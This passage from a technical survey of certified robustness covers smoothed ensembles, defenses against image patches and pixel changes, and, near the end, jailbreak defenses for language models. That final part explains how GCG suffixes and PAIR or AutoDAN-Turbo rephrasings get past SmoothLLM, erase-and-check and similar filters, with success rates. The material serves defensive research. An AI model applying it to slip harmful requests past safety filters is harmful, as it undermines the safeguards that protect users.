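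Ensembling helps less when the members perform unequally. An ensemble of three SmoothAdv networks for ImageNet, trained with different attack budgets, had a certified accuracy of 38.6% at radius 0, below the 40.6% of the best single network, although the ensemble did better at larger radii.

Zhang and colleagues, who combined networks without noise, warn that equal weights can't guarantee a gain when there are few candidate networks. With smoothing, tuning the weights has made little difference. For ten networks trained on noisy images at σ = 0.25, the average radius was 0.541 with equal weights and 0.538 with learned ones. SWEEN (2020), an earlier method for smoothing weighted ensembles, also learns the weights. According to Horváth and colleagues, its analysis doesn't account for the sampling error in each certificate, so it supports statements about average robustness but not about individual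 inputs.

### Making certification cheaper

Certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images took about 4 hours with one ResNet-110 and 41 hours with ten. Horváth and colleagues reduce this in two ways.

The first is adaptive sampling, for a defender who only needs to know whether a chosen radius r holds. The procedure draws 100 noisy copies, then 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 if necessary. It stops as soon as a batch proves that p is high enough for r, or makes it very likely that p is too low. With σ = r = 0.25, p must be at least 84%. If the first 100 copies all agree, the lower bound on p is 92%, so the procedure certifies the input after 100 copies instead of 100,000. To keep the total chance of a false certificate within the permitted 0.1%, each of the four batches is allowed a quarter of it.

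The second method runs the ensemble's members in a fixed order on each noisy copy. If the first K agree, it returns their answer and skips the rest. Unlike in the cascades with false certificates, the stopping rule here is part of the base classifier. The smoothing theorem applies because the rule gives a definite answer for each noisy copy, provided the defender uses the same rule for certification and prediction. With K = 2, ten ResNet-110 networks kept 81% of the ensemble's gain in average radius and certified images 3.25 times faster.

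With both methods and K = 5, certification of the ten-network ensemble was 10 to 67 times faster, depending on the radius. At most radii it was faster than ordinary certification of one network. But a single network can also use adaptive sampling, and the ensemble then takes about five times as long by the paper's timings at σ = 0.25 (for example, 37 minutes against 7 at radius 0.25).

### Diverse gradients and large margins

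Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, ask when an ensemble is provably more robust than its members. Suppose the ensemble's weights add up to 1. For a given wrong class, let m be the weighted average of the members' margins at the input, and g the length of the weighted average of the margins' gradients. The number β limits how fast the gradient of each class score can change. A move of length r can then lower the average margin by at most gr + βr². The ensemble is therefore robust up to r if, for every wrong class,

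gr + βr² ≤ m,

and it can't be robust up to r unless gr − βr² ≤ m. Large margins raise m, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel, which lowers g. For linear members β is zero, the two conditions coincide, and the radius is exactly m/g. For curved members there is a gap between the conditions, and an ensemble that falls into it may or may not be robust.

For two linear members with equal margins that are each robust up to r, the formula guarantees a radius of r/cos(θ/2) for their average, where θ is the angle between their gradients. This radius is 15% larger than r at 60 degrees and 41% larger at 90. Curvature reduces the guarantee. If βr² can reach a tenth of the smaller margin, the gradients must be at least 70 degrees apart before the theorem guarantees any gain. The theorem also compares the ensemble with a radius that both members share, so when one member is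 much more robust than the other, the ensemble can satisfy the theorem and still be less robust than the better member.

An ordinary network has no useful limit on β, but averaging its class probabilities over Gaussian noise ensures that β is at most 2/σ². Since m cannot exceed 1, the sufficient condition then cannot certify a radius above 0.71σ, far below the 3.81σ that ordinary sampling can certify. Checking the condition would also require estimating gradients, which takes a number of samples proportional to the number of pixel values. Yang and colleagues therefore use their theory to guide training, and they certify the finished ensemble in the usual way, by averaging the models' outputs and then voting under noise.

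Diversity-Regularized Training (DRT) adds two penalties to the ordinary training loss for every pair of members that both classify a noisy training image correctly. One is the length of the sum of the two margin gradients, and the other grows as the two margins shrink. GAL also trained for different gradients, but DRT's certificates hold even if training produced no diversity. In that case, the measured p is lower and the certified radius is smaller.

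The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-110 networks.

| Base classifier | Radius 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, noisy images | 47.4% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| Average of three | 53.6% | 29.2% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Average of three with DRT | 57.9% | 34.2% | 24.9% | 16.4% |
| One network, SmoothAdv | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| Average of three | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
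| Average of three with DRT | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% |

Yang and colleagues describe the gain from plain averaging as negligible, usually under two percentage points. But averaging three networks trained on noisy images added about six points at radii 0.5 and 1, close to the nearly eight that Horváth and colleagues got by averaging ten. DRT matters most at large radii. On ImageNet with SmoothAdv, it raised certified accuracy from 27.0% to 30.4% at radius 2 but lowered it from 54.6% to 49.8% at radius 0.

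Yang and colleagues also tried max-margin voting, which returns the answer of the member with the largest gap between its top two class scores. In their analysis, this rule is better when attacks transfer easily between members, and averaging is better when they don't. In practice the choice made little difference. With DRT and SmoothAdv at radius 1.5, max-margin voting certified 30.4% of CIFAR-10 images and averaging certified 30.3%.

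### Combining before or after the noisy vote

*CEAR* trains five networks, each at a different noise level, on the softened class probabilities of a teacher network. It combines their predictions using either a weighted average, which gives more weight to networks with higher certified accuracy, or the geometric median, which is the list of class probabilities with the smallest total distance to the five networks' lists.

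The paper's formulas and algorithm smooth the ensemble as a whole, although its text describes smoothing each network separately. The algorithm adds the same noise to the input of all five networks, combines their outputs into one answer, and counts these answers over many noise draws. The certificate therefore covers the smoothed ensemble, and the usual theorem applies without change. The networks were trained at different noise levels, but this doesn't affect the guarantee as long as certification and prediction use the same level.

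Smoothing each member before combining them can also give a valid certificate, but the calculation is different. A majority vote of smoothed members follows the counting rule for certified members, but the members' chances of a false certificate add up, so each member must be allowed a smaller chance. If the defender averages the members' class probabilities instead, the Gaussian bound gives a lower limit on each member's probability for the correct class, and that class wins as long as the average of these limits exceeds one half.

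Combining the members after the vote loses the benefit of lower variance. In the first table, ten members that are each right on 70% of noisy copies still average 70%, so the radius stays at 0.26. Averaging their scores on each noisy copy instead raises the share of correct copies to 76% and the radius to 0.35. Returning the answer of the smoothed member with the largest radius would be unsound for the same reason a cascade is.

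CEAR's certificate may not cover the system as deployed. The paper describes adding "asynchronous noise" at prediction time to hinder attackers, which seems to mean a separate draw for each member. The ensemble receives five noisy images, all containing the attacker's change, so the change's total length is √5 times as large. A vote over repeated passes of this kind is certified only within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p)/√5. Separate noise also makes the members' margins less correlated, which raises p. For five identical linear members, the two effects cancel exactly. If the system answers from a single pass instead of a vote, it has only the weaker guarantee for one noisy draw.

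In CEAR's experiments on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, the weighted ensemble certified 20% of images at radius 1, compared with 16% for SWEEN and 11% for a single network. However, that single network is a weak baseline, since one that Horváth and colleagues trained on noisy images with the same design and noise level certified 22.0%. Some versions of CEAR also did worse than the paper's own single network. With σ = 0.25 and the geometric median, the full method certified 72% at radius 0, compared with 76% for the single network.

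At least one of the paper's TinyImageNet figures must be wrong. On this set of small photographs in 200 classes, the paper reports that the single network has a certified accuracy of 7% at radius 0.4 and 9% at 0.5, but every image certified at 0.5 is also certified at 0.4. The low success rates of transferred attacks against CEAR are weak evidence of its robustness, because each attack targeted one member at a time.

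### The same budget spent differently

CEAR took about five times as long as a single network on CIFAR-10, and the paper doesn't test a single network given the same amount of time. Horváth and colleagues did make such comparisons. They ran one ResNet-110 on a million noisy copies per image, which takes as much computation as running an ensemble of ten on 100,000.

| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | Certified at 1 | At 1.75 | At 2 | Average radius |
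|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images, one network, 1,000,000 copies | 22.4% | 7.0% | 3.8% | 0.552 |
| Noisy images, ten networks, 100,000 copies | 29.8% | 9.6% | 0% | 0.648 |
| Consistency, one network, 1,000,000 copies | 36.4% | 17.8% | 14.6% | 0.752 |
| Consistency, ten networks, 100,000 copies | 38.6% | 19.8% | 0% | 0.756 |

The ensemble certified more images at every radius up to 1.91, the largest that 100,000 copies can certify. The extra copies helped the single network mainly by raising this cap to about 2.17. With consistency training, the higher cap brought the single network's average radius almost level with the ensemble's. A defender who needs a radius of 2 at this noise level should therefore increase the number of copies before adding networks.

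The result was similar on ImageNet, where three networks with 100,000 copies had an average radius of 1.108 and one network with 300,000 had 1.060.

Five ResNet-20 networks take as long to certify an image as one ResNet-110, and only slightly longer to train. After training on noisy images, the ensemble of five had an average certified radius of 0.615 at σ = 0.5, compared with 0.535 for the ResNet-110. With consistency training, the radii were 0.723 and 0.708, and the two were practically tied at the other two noise levels. But the ResNet-110 was a poor use of the compute, since a single ResNet-20 trained on noisy images reached 0.534.

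A single, better base classifier can certify more images than an ensemble. The diffusion denoiser with fine-tuning on difficult noise, described earlier, certified 46.6% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1, compared with 39.5% for three SmoothAdv networks with DRT. On ImageNet at radius 1 it certified 64%, about 20 percentage points more than any of these ensembles, though on only 100 test images. These comparisons don't hold compute equal, since a diffusion model is much larger than a ResNet.

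The two approaches can also be combined. Horváth and colleagues placed four older denoisers in front of one ordinary classifier and averaged the four sets of scores. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 36.8% for the best single denoiser to 45.8% for all four. They did not try this with diffusion models.

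## Guarantees against patches, changed pixels and altered prompts

Gaussian smoothing protects against changes that are small everywhere. A sticker on a traffic sign instead changes a small area as much as the attacker likes and leaves the rest of the image alone. Repainting a 5 × 5 pixel square in a CIFAR-10 photograph can change the image by an l2 distance of up to 8.7, far beyond the radii that smoothing certified in the experiments described so far. Proofs against such changes usually rely on counting.

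Suppose a classifier predicts by vote, and each vote depends on only part of the input. Changing one part of the input can affect only the votes that use that part. If at most Δ votes are affected, the leading class loses at most Δ votes and a rival gains at most Δ, so the prediction stays the same if the lead was more than 2Δ. Unlike a vote over separately trained networks, this vote needs no verifier, because the base classifier gives the same answer whenever its part of the input is unchanged.

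### Voting over strips of an image

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applies this argument to patches, squares of a known size that the attacker can place anywhere and fill with anything. On CIFAR-10, the base classifier labels one vertical band of four columns at a time, with the rest of the image blanked out. A band can start at any of the 32 columns and wraps around at the edge, so there are 32 votes. A patch five columns wide overlaps the bands that start in its own columns or in the three to their left. That makes 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands, so no such patch can overturn a lead of more than 16 votes.

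For example, if 25 bands vote "cat" and 7 vote "dog", the worst patch switches 8 votes to "dog" and leaves "cat" ahead by 17 to 15. If the count is 24 to 8, the patch can force a tie, and the certificate then depends on the tie-breaking rule. The base classifier may also abstain when a band contains little information. With 17 votes for "cat" and 15 abstentions, the worst outcome is 9 to 8, so "cat" is still certified.

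The bound covers any change within five adjacent columns, even one that runs the full height of the image. But two separate patches, or a single patch 13 columns wide, can reach 16 bands. A prediction could then be certified only if the vote is unanimous and the predicted class wins ties.

With so few bands, the defense can run the base classifier on all of them, so the certificate has no sampling error. Certification takes 32 runs, whereas Gaussian smoothing typically uses 100,000. When Levine and Feizi estimated the vote from random samples instead, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 validation images fell from 57.4% to 50.4%.

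The method certified 57.6% of the test images against 5 × 5 patches and classified 83.8% correctly without an attack. Chiang and colleagues' earlier method, which tracks the range of values each part of a network can take, certified 30.3%. On MNIST, the earlier method certified more images, 60.4% compared with 52.4%. On ImageNet, band voting certified 13.9% of images against patches 42 pixels wide.

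The same proof works if a defender divides an input's features into separate groups and trains one model on each. Suppose a malware detector has 30 such models. An attacker who changes four features affects at most four models, wherever those features are, and so cannot overturn a lead of more than eight votes. However, each model uses only a thirtieth of the information.

### Hiding the patch

Later defenses certified more images by letting each prediction use more of the image. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, covers the image with one square mask at a time, placed so that at least one mask completely hides a patch of the expected size at any position. It runs an ordinary network on each masked image. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, for each mask whose answer differs from the majority, it keeps that mask and adds a second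 mask, trying each one in turn. If the answer never changes, it returns that answer. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

To certify an image, the defender checks that the network gives the right class under every mask and every pair of masks. If it does, no single patch can change the defense's answer. Some mask hides the patch, and under that mask the patched image is identical to the unaltered one. The network therefore gives the right class there, and still does when any second mask is added. A wrong answer can't persist under every second mask, because one of them hides the patch and restores the right class. So the defense returns the right class even if only a minority of the single-mask predictions give it, and no wrong minority answer can replace it if a majority do.

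The table shows ImageNet results for patches that cover 2% of the pixels. PatchGuard (2021) makes each part of the network's output depend on only a small area of the image. Smoothed vision transformers (2021) vote over bands, like Levine and Feizi's method, but use a newer type of network. PatchCURE (2024) is related to PatchCleanser but faster.

| Method | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
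|---|---|---|
| Band voting, 2020 | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard, 2021 | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| Smoothed vision transformer, 2021 | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| PatchCleanser, 2022 | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE, 2024 | 81.4% | 53.4% |

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems (2025)* still cites PatchCleanser's 62.1%, but the newer *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5%. Its method needs only one round of masking, with the masks placed so that exactly six cover any given patch. If the model's predictions on the masked images disagree and some class has exactly six votes, the defense returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority prediction.

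The four theorems in the main text of *CertMask* are about where to place the masks and don't prove that this voting rule works. Suppose there are 36 masks, and the six that hide the patch give the right class. If one more mask also gives the right class and the other 29 all give the same wrong class, no class has exactly six votes, so the defense returns the majority answer, which is wrong. This may happen without the attacker aiming for it, because a mask that hides most of the patch will often restore the right class too. As described, the rule doesn't support a certificate, so PatchCleanser's 62.1% remains the best figure here with a valid proof.

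Masking defenses fail when the masks hide the features a network needs to classify an image. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs with 36 masks, which give 666 single masks and pairs. With a normally trained ResNet-50, it certified 4.8% of 2,000 test images. They traced this to masks over the centre of a sign, which caused errors on 50% to 59% of images in a smaller network, since speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look alike without their digits. Training the ResNet-50 on images covered by random pairs of the same masks raised certified accuracy to 60.0%, with no change to the proof, which holds for any network.

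The guarantees also depend on the size of the patch. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers (2021)* notes that PatchGuard gives no guarantee against patches even slightly larger than planned. PatchCleanser's proof also fails if the patch is too large for any one mask to cover.

### Certifying an image that may already have a patch

PatchCleanser certifies the unaltered image, but a deployed system may receive an image that already contains a patch. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that the usual check always fails on a patched image if the original was certified and the patch fools the unmasked network. The check requires the answers to agree, but the mask that hides the patch restores the original answer, which differs from the unmasked network's answer. The defense still returns the right label, but the user gets no certificate for it.

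Band voting doesn't have this problem. If the received image has a lead of more than 16 votes, removing a patch can't change the answer either, so the classifier would give the original image the same label.

MRCert solves the problem for masks by checking combinations of up to four of them. It returned and certified the right label for 35.1% of ImageNet images that 16-pixel patches had caused the network to misclassify, while PatchCURE certified none. For 32-pixel patches, which cover 2% of the pixels, MRCert did so for 24.8%. The stricter check lowers certified accuracy on unaltered images to 39.5%, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE. The certificate holds only if the image contains at most one patch, and it guarantees only that the label matches the one for the original image.

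A defender who only needs a warning can use a simpler rule and raise an alarm whenever any single mask changes the network's answer. This guarantees detection for certified images but doesn't recover the right label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems (2025)* tested such detectors with real patch attacks and found that the detectors' success rates on ImageNet were close to the certified rates.

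### Changed pixels anywhere in the image

An attacker who can change a few pixels anywhere is harder to contain, because scattered pixels can reach many bands. Randomized ablation, another method by Levine and Feizi, gives the base classifier k randomly chosen pixels and blanks out the others. If the attacker changes ρ of an image's d pixels, the chance that the base classifier receives at least one of them is

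Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The leading class can lose at most this share of the vote, so it keeps its majority if its share is above 1/2 + Δ.

For MNIST, Levine and Feizi got their largest typical guarantees by keeping only 45 of the 784 pixels. One changed pixel can affect 5.7% of the votes, and eight can affect 38%, so the leading class needs 88% of the votes to be certified against eight changes. Twelve changed pixels can affect more than half of the votes, so no base classifier could be certified against them. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose the 45 pixels, so this method has to estimate the vote by sampling.

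Randomized ablation also covers patches, since a patch is one way of changing pixels, but its guarantee against them is weak. A band of four columns on a CIFAR-10 image contains 128 pixels, and a 5 × 5 patch overlaps a quarter of the bands. The same patch would overlap about 97% of random sets of 128 pixels. For it to overlap only a quarter of the random sets, each set could contain only about 12 pixels.

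Counting treats every vote that a change reaches as lost. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) uses the Neyman–Pearson argument that gives the exact bound for Gaussian noise to get an exact bound for noise that randomly replaces some of the input's values. Suppose each value is 0 or 1, the noise flips each value with probability 0.2, and the base classifier is right on 90% of noisy copies. The attacker then flips one value.

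Before the attack, 80% of the noisy copies contain the original value at that position, and after it 20% do. The worst-case base classifier is right on all copies with the original value and on half of the others. This gives 80% + 10% = 90% before the attack and 20% + 40% = 60% after it, so the majority is still right. If the attacker flips two values, the same calculation guarantees only 30%. A certificate against two flips would require the base classifier to be right on at least 96.9% of noisy copies.

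For real images, the calculation involves numbers too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so Lee and colleagues use exact whole numbers of any length. For images the size of ImageNet's, this takes about four days for each combination of noise level and number of changes, but the result applies to every image and network.

On MNIST digits reduced to pure black and white, certified accuracy was 92.1% for one changed pixel, 77.4% for two and 35.7% for five. Trying every possible attack, which was feasible for one or two changes, gave true accuracies of 95.4% and 92.6%. The certificate therefore understates accuracy by about 3 points for one change and 15 for two. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 53.8% for one change, 33.8% for three and 17.6% for seven. Each ImageNet change alters only one of a pixel's three colour values, so a guarantee against seven changes covers only two full pixels.

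### Using what the defender knows about the model

Lee and colleagues show that their bound improves if the defender knows the model's structure, using decision trees as their example.

Suppose a tree tests feature A, then B if A is 1 or C if A is 0, and answers "yes" if the last feature it tests is 1. All three features are 1, and noise flips each independently with probability 0.2. The tree then answers "yes" with probability 0.8. If an attacker can change one feature, changing B does the most harm, lowering that probability to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A certificate that doesn't use the tree's structure guarantees only 0.2, because it must also hold for a tree that tests a single feature.

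If a tree uses each feature at most once, every change affects only one node, and changes in one branch don't affect the other. An algorithm can therefore work upwards from the leaves to find the exact worst case for any number of changes. On a dataset of molecules, each described by 1,024 yes-or-no features, the exact and general bounds on the predicted probability differed by an average of 0.36 for one change and 0.40 for two. No comparable method exists for large neural networks.

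### Random edits to a prompt

Similar defenses exist for language models. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. GCG, a well-known attack, uses an automated search to find a string of characters that looks like nonsense, then appends it to the request. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents SmoothLLM, a defense that makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. SmoothLLM refuses if at least half of the answers are refusals.

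The guarantee for SmoothLLM assumes that the attack string stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. Suppose the prompt has m characters, s of them in the attack string, and the defense changes M characters at random positions. The chance that a single copy defeats the attack is then the chance that at least k of the changes fall in the attack string:

α = sum over i from k to M of C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M).

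With N independent copies, the defense succeeds if at least half of them lead to refusals, which has probability

sum over t from N/2 to N of C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ.

Take a prompt of 200 characters, half of which are the attack string, and let the defense change 10 characters in each copy.

| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | One copy refuses | Success with 10 copies | Success with 50 copies |
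|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 63% | 87% | 97.5% |
| 6 | 37% | 30% | 4.6% |

Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy. If k is 5, extra copies make the defense nearly certain to work, but if k is 6, they make it nearly certain to fail. The guarantee therefore depends on k, which the attacker influences. An attacker who knows about the defense can search for a string that still works after a few changes, and the proof doesn't rule out such a string. The calculation gives the probability that the defense breaks a fragile attack, but a certificate would have to cover every string of a given length.

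Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a step that repairs each altered copy, for example by correcting its spelling or paraphrasing it, before the model answers. The repaired copies look more like ordinary text, which the model handles more predictably. Their theorem states that the vote succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if a single copy leads to a refusal with probability

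α ≥ 1/2 + √( log(1/ε) / (2N) ).

With ten copies, the paper's theorem uses Hoeffding's inequality to guarantee a 95% success rate if α is at least 0.89. The paper is wrong to call this condition necessary and the bound tight, since ten copies succeed more than 99% of the time with α = 0.8. It also recommends a less computationally demanding version with two copies, for which the theorem can't guarantee a success rate above 63% even if every copy leads to a refusal.

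The larger problem is that Lin and colleagues don't prove a lower limit on α for any set of attacks. They assume that α grows at least in proportion to the share of the prompt that the defense alters, and call the rate of growth a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant sets only a maximum rate of change. The guarantee in the paper's title therefore covers only attacks that random edits already defeat most of the time.

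### Checking shortened prompts

Erase-and-check, by Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, has a proof that covers every attack string up to a given length. It uses a safety filter, a classifier that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. To guard against an added ending of up to d tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes), the defense runs the filter on the full prompt and on versions with the last 1 to d tokens removed. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

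Suppose an attacker appends up to d tokens to a harmful request that the filter recognizes. One of the shortened versions that the filter checks is the original request, so the defense rejects the prompt whatever the attacker added. A filter that catches 95% of plain harmful requests therefore catches at least 95% of the same requests with any such ending. If the filter is deterministic, the defense is too, so repeated attempts don't help. The proof makes no assumption about how fragile the attack is, and the defender can measure the 95% rate on plain harmful requests.

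The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, guarding against up to 20 tokens added at the end takes 21 checks. Guarding against one block of up to 20 tokens inserted anywhere takes about 1,800, and guarding against even three tokens in arbitrary places takes about 167,000.

More checks also mean more false alarms, because a harmless prompt passes only if all its shortened versions look harmless. "How do I pick a lock combination that nobody can guess?" is harmless, but without its last five words it becomes "How do I pick a lock?" In tests by Lin and colleagues, Vicuna, an open language model from 2023, correctly followed 38.1% of ordinary instructions without erase-and-check and 19.3% with it.

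### Text and images together

Some systems have to judge text and an image together, because the two can be harmless separately but harmful in combination. An attacker can change both. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* that certifying the text and the image separately doesn't certify the pair.

Suppose the text is a single 0-or-1 value that the noise leaves unchanged with probability 0.8, the image noise has σ = 0.5, and the base classifier is right on 90% of noisy copies. The classifier stays right on at least 60% of copies if the attacker changes only the text value, and on at least 78% if the attacker changes only the image, by an l2 length of 0.25. If the attacker makes both changes, the guarantee drops to 45%, so the right class may lose its majority.

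Delattre and colleagues find the exact worst case by multiplying two ratios for each noisy copy. One is how much more likely the attack has made the copy's text, and the other is how much more likely it has made the copy's image. The worst base classifier is right on all copies whose product is below a single cutoff. With text alone, many copies have exactly the same ratio, which makes the cutoff awkward to compute. The Gaussian image noise spreads the ratios out, so a simple search can find the cutoff.

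The proof requires the text noise and image noise to be independent, and the attacker must stay within limits on both the number of text changes and the image distance. In the main experiments, the attacker could only add tokens at the end of the text, and the noise had a 0.25 probability of replacing each token in that region with a random one. The base classifier was LLaVA-Guard, which labels text-image pairs as safe or unsafe.

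On 100 examples, chosen because at least one method could certify them, the joint method certified an average image radius of 3.76 with one added token, compared with 3.99 for smoothing the image alone. It certified an average of 3.07 added tokens, compared with 3.26 for smoothing the text alone. For three added tokens and an image radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 38%. Almost no examples could be certified against five or more added tokens. If the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average certified number fell to 0.33. One example took about 500 seconds on a high-end graphics card.

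These radii are large partly because the defense labels an input unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe, rather than requiring a majority. An input that looks unsafe on exactly half of its copies has an image radius of 3.91σ under this rule, but would have radius 0 under a majority vote. The certificates cover only "unsafe" labels, which is what a defender needs to stop an attacker from hiding harmful content. However, a single "unsafe" answer among 10,000 noisy copies already puts the estimate above the threshold, so harmless inputs can easily trigger the filter.

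### Rephrased requests

All the proofs about prompts measure an attack by its number of edits, such as changed characters or added tokens. An attacker can instead ask for the same thing in different words. PAIR automates this by using a second language model to write and improve persuasive prompts, and AutoDAN-Turbo combines several such strategies. Lin and colleagues tested both attacks and GCG's nonsense strings on Vicuna. The table gives the success rates of attacks using prompts written against the undefended model.

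| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% |

When Lin and colleagues let PAIR adapt to each defense, its success rate rose to 60% against SmoothLLM, 12% against erase-and-check and 22% against disrupt-and-rectify. Erase-and-check did best, but its proof doesn't cover these attacks. PAIR rephrases the harmful request, so erasing a few tokens won't recover the original, and the defense depends on whether its filter classifies the new wording as harmful.

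A larger edit budget would not solve the problem of paraphrases, because a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning, while one added word can make a harmful request harmless. A proof that covers rephrasing would need a precise definition of which prompts mean the same thing and a filter that classifies all of them correctly. Without both, a defender can only measure how often the filter catches paraphrases people have already tried.
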